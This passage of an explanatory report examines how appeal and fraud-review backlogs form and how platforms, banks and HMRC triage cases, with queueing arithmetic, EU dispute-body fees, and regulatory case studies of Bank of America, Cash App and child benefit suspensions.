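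People seem to file more disputes when they hear they can. Hughes (2026), who runs Appeals Centre Europe, reports in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* that the centre received 128 disputes on the day it published its latest report, the most it had received from individuals in one day. Over the preceding year it had averaged about 66 a day, including disputes from organisations.

Some platforms want users to take disputes to an outside dispute body within six months of the original decision. But users have at least six months to appeal to the platform itself, so anyone who used that whole period would have no time left to go to the outside body. The dispute bodies want no time limit while the content or the record of the decision still exists. For permanently suspended accounts, they propose that platforms keep the relevant information for at least 360 days.

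Some platforms also refuse to discuss a restriction once it has ended. In one example from the ODS Network, a platform removed a post about an election candidate on 26 November and restored it on 3 December, two days after the vote. It then argued that nothing was left to dispute. If that argument succeeded, a platform could avoid outside review by keeping its restrictions short.

A company may offer no telephone line, or reserve human support for paying customers. A subscription of $15 a month would cover nearly ten three-minute reviews, so selling support can turn a cost into a source of income. Help then goes to people who can pay, whether or not they have the strongest case.

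A reversal rate doesn't capture any of this. Agarwal and colleagues recommend that platforms report the share of removals that users were allowed to appeal. That figure would reveal formal exclusions, but not appeal forms that nobody can find.

### Who pays an outside body

The DSA puts nearly all the cost of an out-of-court dispute on the platform. Users pay nothing or a nominal fee, and if they win, the platform must reimburse any fee and their reasonable expenses. Users who lose don't have to cover the platform's costs unless they manifestly acted in bad faith, according to the law as given in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. The body that settles the dispute must charge the platform a reasonable fee that doesn't exceed the body's own costs.

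Fees still vary widely. Verfassungsblog's *Art. 21 DSA Has Come to Life* (2024) collected them from the first four certified bodies, which included User Rights, ADROIT in Malta and a Hungarian body. RTR's *Gebührenordnung der Streitbeilegungsstelle* (2026) lists the current fees of the Austrian media regulator's dispute body.

| Dispute body | Fee to the platform | What the user pays |
|---|---|---|
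| Appeals Centre Europe (2024) | €95 | Now nothing |
| RTR, Austria (2026) | €51.69 to €465.21, plus surcharges | Nothing, or €51.69 for bad faith |
| Hungarian body (2024) | about €125 to €400 | about €10 |
| User Rights, Germany (2024) | about €200 to €700 | Nothing |
| ADROIT, Malta (2024) | about €500 | Nothing |
| ADR Center, Italy | €500, or up to €1,500 if complex | Nothing |

A platform pays more for one basic case at ADR Center than for 300 of the three-minute reviews in the illustration. The fee pays for a more thorough examination, but it also has to cover the work of rejecting inadmissible cases, for which ADR Center charges nothing. User Rights had to read all 8,749 cases it received, though nearly half were inadmissible.

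How a body calculates its fee affects how platforms behave. Under a flat fee of €95, a platform pays the same whether or not it sends the disputed post, and not responding saves the staff time needed to find it. At €95 each, the 7,378 default rulings that Appeals Centre Europe issued in the year to March 2026 would cost platforms about €700,000.

RTR instead bases its fee on how quickly the platform gives a full answer. An answer within 14 days costs €51.69, and one that takes more than 45 days costs €465.21. Missing the deadline adds €310.14, so a very late answer can cost €775.35, or 15 times as much as a prompt one. An answer that does not seriously address the case can also add €310.14. These charges give the platform a reason to cooperate, though according to DSA Observatory, a complex onboarding process on the platform side hindered cooperation in about 44% of RTR's admissible cases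 under its earlier rules.

Discounts for settling early are more controversial. ADR Center charges the platform €250 if it reverses its decision before a ruling, and €500 if the case goes to a ruling, whoever wins. A platform that is sure it was right can therefore save €250 by giving in. Verfassungsblog warns that such discounts may lead platforms to restore posts they should have kept down.

User Rights also offers a discount when platforms reverse their decisions early, which they did in 35.8% of its completed cases. The rate was more than half for one platform and only about 2% for another. Both faced the same fee rules, so the discount cannot be the main reason for the difference. Some platforms have tried to avoid even the reduced fee by restoring an account after the body contacts them, then saying that no dispute exists and refusing to pay.

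The fee tables leave out the time users spend gathering evidence and any money they pay a lawyer. Platforms must reimburse "reasonable" expenses, but the ODS Network says it is unclear which expenses count and how users should claim them. Users who win may still gain little. At User Rights, complainants ultimately got what they wanted in 69% of cases about TikTok but in fewer than 7% of those about Meta's platforms.

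In principle, these fees could correct the incentive to ignore appeals, because a platform that wrongly rejects one risks paying for an outside dispute. But there is currently only about one outside dispute for every 3,000 appeals to the platforms, so a €95 fee averages about 3 cents per appeal and a €500 fee about 17 cents. Both are far less than the 94 cents the platform in the earlier example saved by not reviewing the seller's appeal.

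## How backlogs form and how cases are chosen for review

Even a company that intends to review every case can fall behind. Its backlog consists of the cases that have arrived and still await a decision. If Q is today's backlog, A the number of new cases and K the number the team can complete in a day, then

tomorrow's backlog = max(0, Q + A − K).

The "max" keeps the backlog from falling below zero. Reviewers can empty the queue on a quiet day, but they can't start on cases that don't exist yet, so their spare time doesn't reduce the next day's work.

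Utilisation is the amount of work that arrives divided by the amount the team can complete in the same time. A team that can decide 10,000 cases a day and normally receives 9,500 has a utilisation of 95%. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* cites an estimate of 600 to 800 items per moderator per day, so a team with this capacity might have 13 to 17 people if it makes quick first decisions. It would need about 70 people if it handled appeals that take three minutes each.

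### Why waits grow

At 95% the team has a little time to spare on average. But cases arrive irregularly, and some take much longer than others. A reviewer who falls behind can catch up only in spare time, which shrinks as utilisation rises. For one reviewer, a standard result from queueing theory is

average wait = handling time × u ÷ (1 − u),

where u is utilisation. The formula assumes that cases arrive independently of each other and that handling times vary widely. As u approaches 1, the divisor approaches zero and the wait grows without limit.

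| Utilisation | Average wait, one reviewer with three-minute cases | Time for a team with a capacity of 10,000 a day to clear 50,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 minutes | 10 days |
| 80% | 12 minutes | 25 days |
| 90% | 27 minutes | 50 days |
| 95% | 57 minutes | 100 days |
| 99% | nearly 5 hours | 500 days |

Large teams handle random clusters of cases better than small teams do. If 70 people share one queue, a cluster spreads across all of them, and the average wait at 95% utilization is under a minute. But even a large team can't absorb a rise in arrivals that lasts for days.

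Suppose a team can review 10,000 cases a day and normally receives 9,500. If 20,000 cases a day arrive for five days, the backlog reaches 50,000. When arrivals return to normal, the team can clear only 500 old cases a day, so it needs 100 days to catch up. If it takes the oldest cases first, someone who appeals at the end of the surge waits five days, and someone who appeals 50 days later still waits two and a half. The 52,500 extra cases delay about a million cases in total, because everyone who appeals before the backlog clears has to wait.

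If the surge lasted ten days instead of five, the backlog and the time needed to clear it would both double, so the total time people spend waiting would quadruple. With 10% overtime, the team could decide 11,000 cases a day, which would triple its spare capacity and clear the original backlog in 33 days.

### Why errors arrive together

Human mistakes are usually scattered because a moderator misreads one post at a time. Software applies the same rule to every matching item, so a bad rule or faulty model update produces thousands of mistakes at once, and the appeals follow within days. The bug that more than doubled Meta's false positives in late 2025 was one such error. The formula for the average wait assumes that appeals arrive independently, so it underestimates the wait in these cases.

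The number of incoming cases can also jump for reasons outside the reviewing organisation. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) reports that the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before. The trade press linked the jump to the use of AI to draft applications, and AI can also make appeals easier to write.

Hiring is too slow to prevent the backlog. Suppose the team in the example starts recruiting ten more people on the day the surge ends, with four weeks for recruitment and two for training. When the new reviewers start, 29,000 cases are left. They add 1,400 decisions a day, so the team clears the backlog 57 days after the surge ends instead of 100. But this help arrives after the longest waits, and experienced reviewers have to spend time training the new ones instead of deciding cases.

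If staff trace the appeals to one bad rule, the company can reverse all the decisions made under it, including those that nobody appealed. This is faster than reviewing each appeal separately, but it will also reverse some correct decisions. Someone first has to notice the pattern, which is hard if each reviewer sees only one case at a time.

### Letting the software decide more

A company that can't review everything needs triage, which means rules for which cases a person sees and in what order. The quickest way to shorten a queue of flagged cases is to move a threshold. As described earlier, lowering the upper threshold means some people lose harmless posts. Raising the lower one leaves more violations up, which harms the people they target.

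Sending reviewers only an uncertain middle band of cases can harm people about whom the software is confident but wrong, because no one reviews their cases. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) measured this problem in language models that answer financial questions. When reviewers could check 20% of the answers, and the system chose those that looked least certain, they caught only 7% to 25% of the confident errors. Checking 20% at random would have caught about 20%. Choosing answers by signals from inside the model caught 26% to 40%.

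Muric and Minton recommend a middle band for both fraud detection and content moderation, but the real system they tested it on matched duplicate records. They also assumed that the system's scores were accurate probabilities.

The band may also have to be very wide. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, tested a method for setting the band on 15 public datasets, including one of 284,807 card payments. For each case, the method lists the labels it can't rule out at a chosen error rate. The software acts if the list contains only "fraud" or only "honest", but abstains and leaves the decision to a person if it contains both or neither.

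The researchers counted a missed fraud, or its equivalent in the other datasets, as ten times as costly as a false alarm. The rule with the lowest average cost sent 71.9% of cases to people. At that rate, a team that can review 10,000 cases a day could support a service with fewer than 14,000 cases a day. The reported cost was so low that it can include almost nothing for the reviews themselves. When a review cost half as much as a false alarm, sending some cases to people still had a lower average cost than a purely automatic threshold (0.313 per case against 0.510), but the advantage was smaller.

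A standard version of the method aimed to include the correct label in 90% of all cases. On a dataset of truck failures, it did so for fewer than 1% of the actual failures with some models, because failures were rare enough that it could meet the target on working trucks alone. Setting a separate target for each label largely solved the problem. For limited staff, Singh and colleagues state that utilisation must stay below 1 and propose tolerating more errors when reviewers are short of time, but they did not test this part.

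### Adjusting to the queue

Lykouris and Weng propose a rule that takes the backlog into account. In their model, the software sees only what type of post it is dealing with and keeps or removes the post according to the average harm of that type. A reviewer sees the harm of the individual post. The model counts three losses:

- **Wrong classification:** the software has too few reviewed examples and misjudges whether a type is harmful on average.
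- **Posts never reviewed:** the software is right about the type but wrong about an unusual post, such as a threat that resembles ordinary banter.
- **Delay:** a wrong decision goes on doing harm while the post waits for a reviewer.

Sending more posts to reviewers reduces the first two losses and increases the third. The rule, called BACID, sends a post to them if

β × r × ℓ ≥ q.

Here r is the expected loss per hour if nobody reviews the post, ℓ is the number of hours people will view it, and q is the number of posts of the same type waiting for review. The platform chooses the weight β. With β at 0.1, a post with an expected loss of 0.4 per hour over 100 hours scores 4, so it joins the queue only if four or fewer posts of the same type are ahead of it. A post needs a higher total expected loss to join a longer queue.

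Lykouris and Weng compared the BACID rule with an idealised benchmark that has the same staff. They proved that BACID's extra loss grows at most with the square root of a post's lifetime. The extra loss from reviewing nothing, or from sending everything to reviewers, can grow in proportion to the lifetime. If posts stay relevant for 100 times as long, the limit on BACID's extra loss rises tenfold, while the extra loss from the other two approaches can rise a hundredfold.

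The tests of the rule, BACID, used only simulated posts. Staffing fell from nine reviewers to two for a fifth of the time, and BACID did much better than five alternatives, including one that adjusted to arrivals and staffing but did not account for the actual queue. The model assumes that reviewers never make mistakes.

Even a rule that responds to the queue can neglect a whole category. In another of their simulations, a version of the rule that had to learn how harmful each type of post was never sent reviewers any posts of a type that was harmful 95% of the time, because another type always had a longer queue. The harmful posts therefore stayed up. The reserved place for informative posts, mentioned earlier, prevented this.

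Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, study a language model that can pass questions to human experts. The best policy is to ask an expert whenever the model's chance of being right is below

1 − M ÷ c,

where c is the cost of a wrong answer and M is the full cost of one more review, including the extra wait it causes for later cases. Suppose a wrong answer costs $10 and a review $1. With no queue, the threshold is 90%. If the queue is long enough for one more case to cause $4 of delay, M rises to $5 and the threshold falls to 50%. An answer with a 70% chance of being right would go to an expert on a quiet day and straight to the user on a busy one. The user who happens to ask at a busy time loses.

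The researchers tested their algorithm on real mathematics and medical exam questions, but they simulated the expert queue and assumed the experts were always right. Accounting for the queue made no difference when experts answered each question before the next one arrived, but it became essential once they fell behind.

Reviewers may also consider the backlog when deciding what to check. In the model in *Queue & AI* (2026), checking one item delays everything behind it, so people become more selective as congestion increases. If 40 cases are waiting, one extra minute on the current case adds a total of 40 minutes of waiting.

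### Choosing the order

A platform can rank queued cases by the harm each hour of delay would cause. For a post that may break the rules, a common measure of harm is the number of people who will see it. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025) describes three existing ranking methods. LinkedIn has ranked posts by the probability of a violation alone. Meta has multiplied that probability by the post's recent views, and a simulator of Meta's system used predicted future views in place of recent views.

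Nobody knows a post's future views, which matters when choosing what to review first. Suppose one text post and one video arrive every hour, and the only reviewer can check one item an hour. Without review, a text post gets 2,000 views an hour for five hours. A video gets 3,000 in its first hour, then is equally likely to get none or 6,000 an hour for four more hours. Ranking by current views or by expected future views puts every new video first, so the reviewer never reaches the text posts and each one gets its full 10,000 views.

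It is better to wait an hour before deciding whether to review the video. If it becomes popular, the reviewer checks it next. If it doesn't, the reviewer can check a text post instead. Waiting reduces the average number of views of unreviewed posts from 10,000 an hour to 8,000.

The practical version of this idea adds recent views to a capped prediction of future views, then multiplies the sum by the probability of a violation. The cap keeps a small chance of enormous popularity from dominating the ranking. Gocmen and colleagues tested the method on the real daily views of 14,041 YouTube videos, but they generated the violation probabilities at random. Reviewers in the simulation could check between 1% and 20% of the queue. The method reduced views of violating videos by at least 3.6% compared with existing practice, or achieved the same result with 11% to 20% fewer reviewer hours. The improvement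 was weaker on simulated advertisements. The paper does not report a trial on a live platform. Meta funded the research and employs two of the four authors.

Ranking by views disadvantages anyone harmed by a post with a small audience, such as a pupil bullied by a few classmates. It works even worse for appeals, because a removed post gets no views and would go to the bottom of the list however unjust the removal was. To rank appeals by harm, a platform would have to estimate the audience or income that the user is losing.

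### Samples, caps and deadlines

Random sampling gives every case the same chance of review, whether it concerns a death threat or a rude joke. Suppose a company receives 100,000 appeals, 30,000 of which deserve to succeed, and reviews a random 10%. Reviewers will restore about 3,000 posts, and about 27,000 equally deserving appeals will go unreviewed. Sampling is much more useful for finding the cause of a surge in appeals. If one bad rule produced half of them, about 50 in a random sample of 100 will involve that rule.

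Random samples can also show where software needs supervision. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) proposes a framework in which fraud teams automate decisions only in score ranges where completed random audits support it, and analysts review the remaining cases. This approach is cautious, but a team that falls behind on its audits could have more cases to review when it is already short of time.

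A company can also set a fixed cap on reviewer hours. This limits the budget and the reviewers' workload, but not the backlog. If the cap allows 10,000 reviews a day and 10,500 cases arrive, the backlog grows by 500 a day and reaches 182,500 after a year. This harms the people at the back of the queue and anyone whose case the company eventually drops.

Naito examines caps for institutions such as patent offices, courts and academic journals, where anyone can submit work. If the total reviewing load grows at a steady annual rate g and capacity stays fixed, the load exceeds capacity after

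ln(capacity ÷ current load) ÷ ln(1 + g) years.

With 10% annual growth, the team that receives 9,500 cases and can decide 10,000 would have more cases than it can handle in about six and a half months. Doubling capacity would delay that point by a little over seven years, but by only 2.6 years at 30% growth. Naito therefore proposes slowing the growth itself. An institution would estimate the work in each submission from features it can count, such as length and number of citations, and admit only as much work as its reviewers can handle. Submissions over the cap could still get in after a wait tied to the submitter's identity.

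In simulations, this delayed overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening review alone. In most runs, the benefit disappeared if the effect on submissions faded within about six years. Naito assumed the parameters rather than estimating them from real data. If applied to appeals, a score based on length would penalise users who explained their case fully.

The harm from a cap also depends on what happens to a case that nobody reviews in time. A frozen account stays frozen, but on Pix, Brazil's instant payment system, a bank may hold a suspicious payment for only 30 minutes by day or 60 at night. If no analyst has decided by then, the payment goes through and the bank can't reverse it. Victims can ask for their money back, but in 2025 the official recovery scheme returned only 9% of the value of accepted claims.

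Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues (2026) simulated this system in *PixSim*, using data from Brazil's central bank. Under one fixed rule, 52% of alerts expired before an analyst reached them. Scheduling the same number of staff hours to match when alerts arrived cut this to 2%. A company should probably try rescheduling staff before it drops any cases, although the result comes from a simulation. The simulator closely reproduced the recovery rate for 2025 but not for February to April 2026.

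A rule that adjusts to the queue is not always better than a fixed one. In the simulation with a full team, a fixed rule did better than the queue-aware rule the researchers tested, but it lost that advantage when the team was halved.

### How Reddit moderators choose

Reviewers often use simple methods to choose their next case. On Reddit, volunteers moderate each community and share a queue of posts that users have reported or filters have held back. For *Think about it like you're a firefighter*, Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2025) surveyed 110 of these moderators, 106 of whom used the queue. Just over half of those 106 (56) said they worked through it in order at least some of the time.

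Some reviewers start with the newest items to catch trouble while it is happening. Others start with the oldest, which one moderator called "the fairer option". In the surge example, the total waiting time is the same either way, but it is distributed differently. With the oldest first, about a million people wait, none for more than five days. With the newest first, new cases get a decision the same day, while the 50,000 left over from the surge wait for 50 days on average and up to 100. But if a decision is useful only within two days, then for 60 days after the surge, reviewers taking the oldest first would reach every case too late.

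Moderators also disagree about what to review first. Some begin with user reports because these are more likely to reflect a real problem. Others begin with filtered posts so they can quickly restore any that the software held back by mistake. One moderator advised newcomers to begin with user reports but personally started with a queue that included filtered posts.

Only a handful of moderators described anything close to ranking by harm, such as clearing the obvious cases and then working from oldest to newest, with severe ones first. One moderator compared reports to smoke alarms and suggested looking for clusters, since several alarms together probably mean a bigger fire. Clusters might also help a reviewer notice a bad automated rule.

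Some moderators skip cases they are unsure about and leave them for a colleague, sometimes without a note. As a result, difficult cases can wait longest, even though they most need human judgement.

The survey shows the range of methods better than how common each one is, because the researchers recruited through communities whose moderators had posted in forums about moderation. These moderators are also volunteers who choose their own hours, so they may work differently from paid staff. Their queues can be short, too. One moderator usually had fewer than 150 items and cleared them in under ten minutes, or about four seconds each.

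Reviewers who share a queue can also duplicate each other's work. Of the moderators, 74.5% had found themselves working on the same item as a colleague. Most said this was rare or occasional, but some in large communities said it happened often, and one complained that it wasted time when there was almost always a backlog. If 5% of the reviews in the earlier example were duplicates, the team would decide only 9,500 different cases a day, the same number that normally arrives, so it would never clear the backlog of 50,000.

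## Fraud teams: alerts, frozen accounts and disputed payments

Banks and payment companies have the same trouble with queues. Their analysts do three kinds of work that people often group together as fraud review. In payment fraud, they decide whether to let a flagged payment through. In money-laundering work, they decide whether to report a customer to the authorities. In disputes, they decide whether to refund a customer who says someone else took their money.

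One payment can lead to an alert, a frozen account and a dispute. Suppose a bank's model flags a $900 transfer to someone the customer has never paid before. The bank messages the customer, who doesn't reply, so an analyst opens the case. The analyst compares the device, location and amount with the customer's earlier payments, looks for complaints about the recipient and may phone the customer. If everything fits, the analyst releases the payment. Otherwise the analyst declines it and may freeze the account. If the recipient's account seems to be collecting stolen money, colleagues investigate it for laundering. If the analyst released the payment by mistake, the customer may dispute it the next day.

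| | Payment fraud | Money laundering | Customer dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the case | A suspicious payment | An unusual pattern in an account | A customer's claim |
| Usual time to decide | Minutes to hours | Weeks | Days to weeks |
| Decision | Release, decline or freeze | Dismiss or report | Refund or refuse |
| Harm if the analyst wrongly suspects the customer | The customer can't pay | The authorities get a report on an honest person, who may also lose the account | A victim of theft gets no refund |

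The company often has to act before it knows the facts. On an instant payment system such as Brazil's Pix, it can rarely recover the money once a payment goes through. When a customer disputes a payment, US law generally gives the company ten business days to investigate, or 45 days if it credits the customer in the meantime. A false claimant can spend that credit before the investigation ends. US law also bars companies from telling customers that they have been reported for suspected laundering, since a launderer could then move the money. Honest customers may therefore lose their accounts without learning what they are suspected of. But the ban does not stop the company from telling customers that their account is frozen or how to appeal.

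### Why most alerts are false

Fraud is rare, so even a good model produces mostly false alarms. In a hypothetical example, customers make 10 million payments in a day, of which 0.1% are fraudulent. The model flags 80% of the fraudulent payments and 0.5% of the honest ones. That produces 8,000 alerts about fraudulent payments and 49,950 about honest ones, so only about 14% of the 57,950 alerts are correct.

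In general, if p is the prevalence of fraud, r the share of fraud that the model flags and f the share of honest payments that it flags, then

precision = p × r ÷ (p × r + (1 − p) × f).

The model in the example lets 99.5% of honest payments through. But because honest payments outnumber fraudulent ones by 999 to one, it flags six honest payments for every fraud it catches. If it flagged honest payments at random, someone who made one payment a day would have an 84% chance of at least one false alert in a year.

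At ten minutes each, the day's alerts take about 9,660 hours to review. If analysts spend 65% of an eight-hour shift on alerts, the productive share assumed earlier, each reviews for 5.2 hours. The bank would need about 1,860 analysts on duty each day. If it processes payments every day and each analyst works five days a week, it would need about 2,600 on its payroll.

| | Alerts per day | Share that are fraud | Analysts on duty |
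|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 57,950 | 14% | 1,860 |
| Model catches 90% of fraud instead of 80% | 58,950 | 15% | 1,890 |
| Model flags 0.25% of honest payments instead of 0.5% | 32,975 | 24% | 1,060 |
| Fraud is half as common | 53,975 | 7% | 1,730 |

Halving the false alarms frees about 800 analysts, while catching another 1,000 frauds takes only about 30 more analysts. If fraud becomes half as common, the workload hardly changes, because almost all of it comes from false alarms about honest customers. However, a bank usually can't adjust the false alarm rate and the detection rate separately, because with the same model, a higher threshold reduces false alarms but also lets more fraud through.

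Banks avoid much of this work by messaging the customer first, as Shen and Kurshan describe. If messages settled 80% of the alerts, about 370 analysts could handle the rest. Messaging works well when a thief has copied a card, because the real customer still has the phone. But if a thief has the phone, or a swindler has persuaded the customer to send the money, messaging works badly because the thief or the customer will reply that the payment is fine.

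Reviewing alerts can still be worth the cost to the bank. At $20 an hour, each alert costs $5.13 to review, or about $37 for every fraud caught, so reviewing an average alert pays if the bank would lose more than $37 to the fraud. It doesn't pay for a $20 payment, so a bank that counts only its own costs will let the software decide. The calculation leaves out the 49,950 legitimate payments that the bank delays or declines each day, just as the platform in the earlier example ignored the seller's loss.

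### Bank of America's fraud filter

Bank of America stopped having analysts review many disputes when it introduced the three-indicator filter described earlier. The filter flagged claims from more than 100,000 cardholders. The CFPB found that by June 2021 the bank had rejected about 188,000 claims without further investigation.

Many customers had trouble filing a claim. They could not file online or at a branch, so they had to phone the main call centre for prepaid cards and wait for a transfer to a separate claims unit, which had fewer than 300 outsourced agents for the whole country until at least September 2020. From May to July 2020, callers waited nearly two hours on average to reach that unit. The bank advertised help at all hours, but the unit closed at night and on Sundays. Callers who gave up never entered the claims queue, so the surge in claims, which the bank considered unmanageable,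 probably understated the number of customers who needed help.

The bank also used the filter to undo human decisions. In California, it ran the filter on more than 11,000 older claims that it had already investigated and paid, then took the money back. Until at least December 2021, it corrected these reversals only for customers who asked for reconsideration.

By sending Californians with frozen accounts to the state employment agency, the bank in effect moved its backlog to an office that was already overwhelmed. In July 2020 the agency had about 1,400 staff for an average of 6.7 million calls a week, so each employee would have had to answer a call every 30 seconds throughout a 40-hour week. Bank staff had met the agency dozens of times that summer but did not mention the filter before switching it on. Customers went without their benefits for weeks and sometimes months, and some lost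 homes or cars.

In *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement*, its announcement of the case, the CFPB acknowledged widespread identity theft against genuine cardholders and a significant number of criminals who had obtained unemployment benefits and then filed false claims to get more money. If the bank had paid every claim, it would have paid these criminals too, but its automatic filter also rejected claims from real victims of theft. The CFPB did not publish how many of the rejections were correct, so the filter's precision is unknown.

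The bank had called detailed review "unmanageable", but time was probably a bigger obstacle than cost. Spending a full hour on each of the 188,000 claims would have occupied about 200 investigators for the 36 weeks that the filter was in use, and would have cost $5.8 million at the illustrative $20 an hour. The bank would have needed weeks to recruit and train people, and the actual workload may have been several times larger. Still, two regulators fined the bank $225 million in total, and the CFPB expected it to pay customers hundreds of millions more.

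In March 2021 the bank began using the same filter to block cards instead of freezing accounts, which was less harmful because customers could unblock a card by proving their identity to the bank itself. The CFPB's order went further and prohibited the bank from rejecting a claim or freezing one of these accounts solely because of an automated filter.

Regulators have since closed some of these cases. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the US bank regulator that imposed $125 million of the fines, ended its own order in June 2026, according to *BofA Exits Biden-Era OCC Order Over Pandemic Relief Lapses* (Hill, 2026). The CFPB (2025) ended a similar order over unemployment cards at U.S. Bank after the bank paid a $15 million penalty and made payments to customers.

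### Cash App's two backlogs

Block, which runs the payment service Cash App, fell behind on both money-laundering alerts and customers' disputes. According to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Consent Order* (2025), the backlog of alerts grew from about 18,000 in 2018 to more than 169,000 by 2020. The department attributed the increase partly to new monitoring tools, which raised more alerts, and partly to Block's failure to predict how many analysts its growing customer base would require.

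If the backlog took two years to grow, the daily shortfall may have been small, at about 200 alerts. At 25 minutes of paid time per alert, as in the Rwandan scenario, about 15 more analysts could have kept the backlog from growing. Clearing all 169,000 alerts afterwards would take about 34 people a full year at the same pace.

Block's procedures gave analysts 60 days from an alert to recommend whether to report the activity. From February 2021 to September 2022, case investigations began an average of 70 days after the alert, and Block filed its reports after an average of 129 days. Some reports took more than a year. Such delays do little immediate harm to the customer under suspicion, whose account may keep working, but they can let a criminal keep robbing other people.

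Customers have to wait while their disputes are resolved. Cash App had no live telephone support until February 2021, according to the CFPB's 2025 order, whose findings Block neither admitted nor denied. The number printed on its payment card led to a recording that sent callers back to the app. Many people searched online for another number, and swindlers posted fake ones. The swindlers sometimes told callers to install software that let them empty the callers' accounts, so the lack of support led to new fraud and more disputes.

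Customers who wrote through the app often received standard messages. Block used three kinds that delayed cases or closed them without solving anything:

- A request for more information asked for details that the law did not require. If the customer didn't answer, Block stopped investigating or never began.
- A "pushback" message told the customer that Block could do nothing more. To continue, the customer had to open a new case and repeat the whole story.
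- An "inquiry" message, sent in bulk to old cases, asked whether the problem was still unresolved. Nobody had worked on it, but sending the message removed the case from the queue.

A manager would have seen the problem by counting decided cases and new cases from customers who had already written. The length of that queue alone would have looked like progress.

Block also saved investigators' time by sometimes refusing a refund only because the disputed payment came from a device the customer regularly used, or because the customer had paid the recipient before. Both facts make fraud less likely, but a thief who has stolen the customer's phone is also using a regular device, so an investigator would need to ask what had happened to the phone.

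Block's handling of chargebacks shows how a company can profit from refusing claims by default. A chargeback is a request from the customer's bank to reverse a card payment. From 2019 to at least 2023, Block challenged at least 75% of the chargebacks on payments between individuals without checking whether the customer had authorised the payment. Block gave in nearly every time a bank insisted, but insisting takes time and money, and not all banks did. Between 2019 and 2022, Block avoided paying 25% to 36% of chargebacks.

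When Block froze or closed an account, it told the customer only that they had violated the terms of service. It created an appeals process around 2021 but did not tell affected customers about it. Those who found it had to wait for a decision, and even when they won, Block regularly took weeks to unfreeze the account. Some customers could have withdrawn their money during that time but didn't know it.

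The CFPB ordered Block to change this. Within 24 hours of restricting an account, Block must explain the decision in writing and describe how to appeal, unless law enforcement forbids it. It must decide an appeal within ten business days and give reasons for a refusal. Customers must be able to speak to a person for at least 12 hours a day and exchange messages with one for at least 18. The order does not require a person to decide the appeal, so Block could use software to meet the deadline, provided that the customer receives an explanation.

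Compensation for a freeze was small. Block had to set aside $75 million for all affected customers and pay up to $120 million, but someone locked out for two weeks or more could get at most $50. Accounts holding less than $25 did not qualify, nor did some others, such as those Block froze at law enforcement's request. The penalties were $55 million to the CFPB and $40 million to New York.

### Child benefit and travel records

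Governments use similar systems to look for benefit fraud. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families, most of whom must live in the UK to qualify. In 2025 it suspended payments to 23,794 claimants whose travel records suggested they had moved abroad. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how, after a promising pilot, a shortage of experienced staff led the scheme to stop payments to thousands of eligible families.

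HMRC first tested the idea in 2024 on a random sample of 200,000 claimants. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for borders, picked out those who seemed to have been out of the UK for more than 12 weeks. Experienced HMRC staff then checked payroll tax records and dropped the 12% who still appeared to have a UK job. HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 and found 61% of them ineligible, compared with 50% in its other child benefit investigations.

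The staff knew that travel data alone were unreliable. Airlines send passenger lists before departure, so the data include people who never boarded. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that one wrongly flagged family had cancelled their trip because their child had a seizure at the departure gate. HMRC used only flight records, so someone who flew out and came home by ferry also seemed to have stayed abroad.

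For the larger rollout in August 2025, HMRC planned to use staff with compliance experience, but they weren't available in time, so it brought in temporary workers. Checking payroll records takes judgement, for example about gaps in pay or foreign employers, and HMRC considered this too hard for the temporary workers. It therefore moved the check to the end of the process, after the suspension. Staff made that decision at a workshop, without a formal risk assessment or approval from senior managers.

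Two other changes made things worse. The Home Office searched five years of travel instead of one, which HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. Anyone flagged for a trip to most European countries received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions, up from six pages in the pilot. HMRC had not tested the longer form.

HMRC told the National Audit Office that employees, not software, decided to suspend each payment. But those employees lacked the payroll check that had helped their predecessors recognise many eligible families.

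Skipping the early check saved skilled work at the start but created a lot of other work later, including phone calls. Weekly calls rose as the enquiries increased, from 132 in the week of 15 September to 3,205 in the week of 27 October. By February, HMRC had handled more than 22,500 calls, nearly one for every suspended claimant.

HMRC stopped opening new cases at the end of October. It let claimants confirm their eligibility by phone and trained the temporary staff to do a simpler version of the payroll check. By mid-November that check had restored 5,327 payments automatically. If HMRC had removed those cases before suspending anyone, about half of the remaining claimants would have turned out to be ineligible, instead of 39%. The simpler check was less rigorous than the pilot's and probably let some ineligible people through, but the temporary staff learned it within weeks.

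By 27 July, HMRC had confirmed about 14,400 claimants as eligible and about 9,300 as ineligible, according to a letter from its chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), to Parliament's Treasury Committee. In Northern Ireland, 744 of 826 (90%) were eligible. Many people there fly out of the UK but return over the land border from Ireland, where no airline records them.

Earlier figures were very different. By December, only 8% of closed cases were ineligible, because staff could quickly restore payments to people who proved their eligibility, while other cases took longer to settle. By February the share had risen to 41%. A fraud team that measures its precision while it still has a backlog can therefore get badly misleading results.

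Even the final 39% is uncertain. HMRC ended payments to people who did not reply, so some of the 9,300 counted as ineligible may have been eligible but ill, busy or unable to complete the form. Letting people confirm their eligibility by phone could also have allowed some ineligible people to keep their payments. Claimants could ask HMRC to reconsider, and there had been about 300 reconsiderations by the end of April. The ineligible total fell from about 9,600 in March to 9,300 in July.

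HMRC estimates that the scheme saved about £60 million, and that fraud and error cost child benefit £270 million a year. The scheme's precision of 39% was nearly three times that of the payment model in the illustration. The harm came largely from stopping payments before asking questions. A family with one child goes without £27.05 a week, or about £216 over eight weeks. HMRC eventually backdated the payments. By April 2026, it had also paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, an average of £63 each.

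HMRC pointed out that complaints about child benefit had not increased overall. That is weak evidence that claimants were content, because people struggling with a 14-page form and a phone queue may not also file a complaint.

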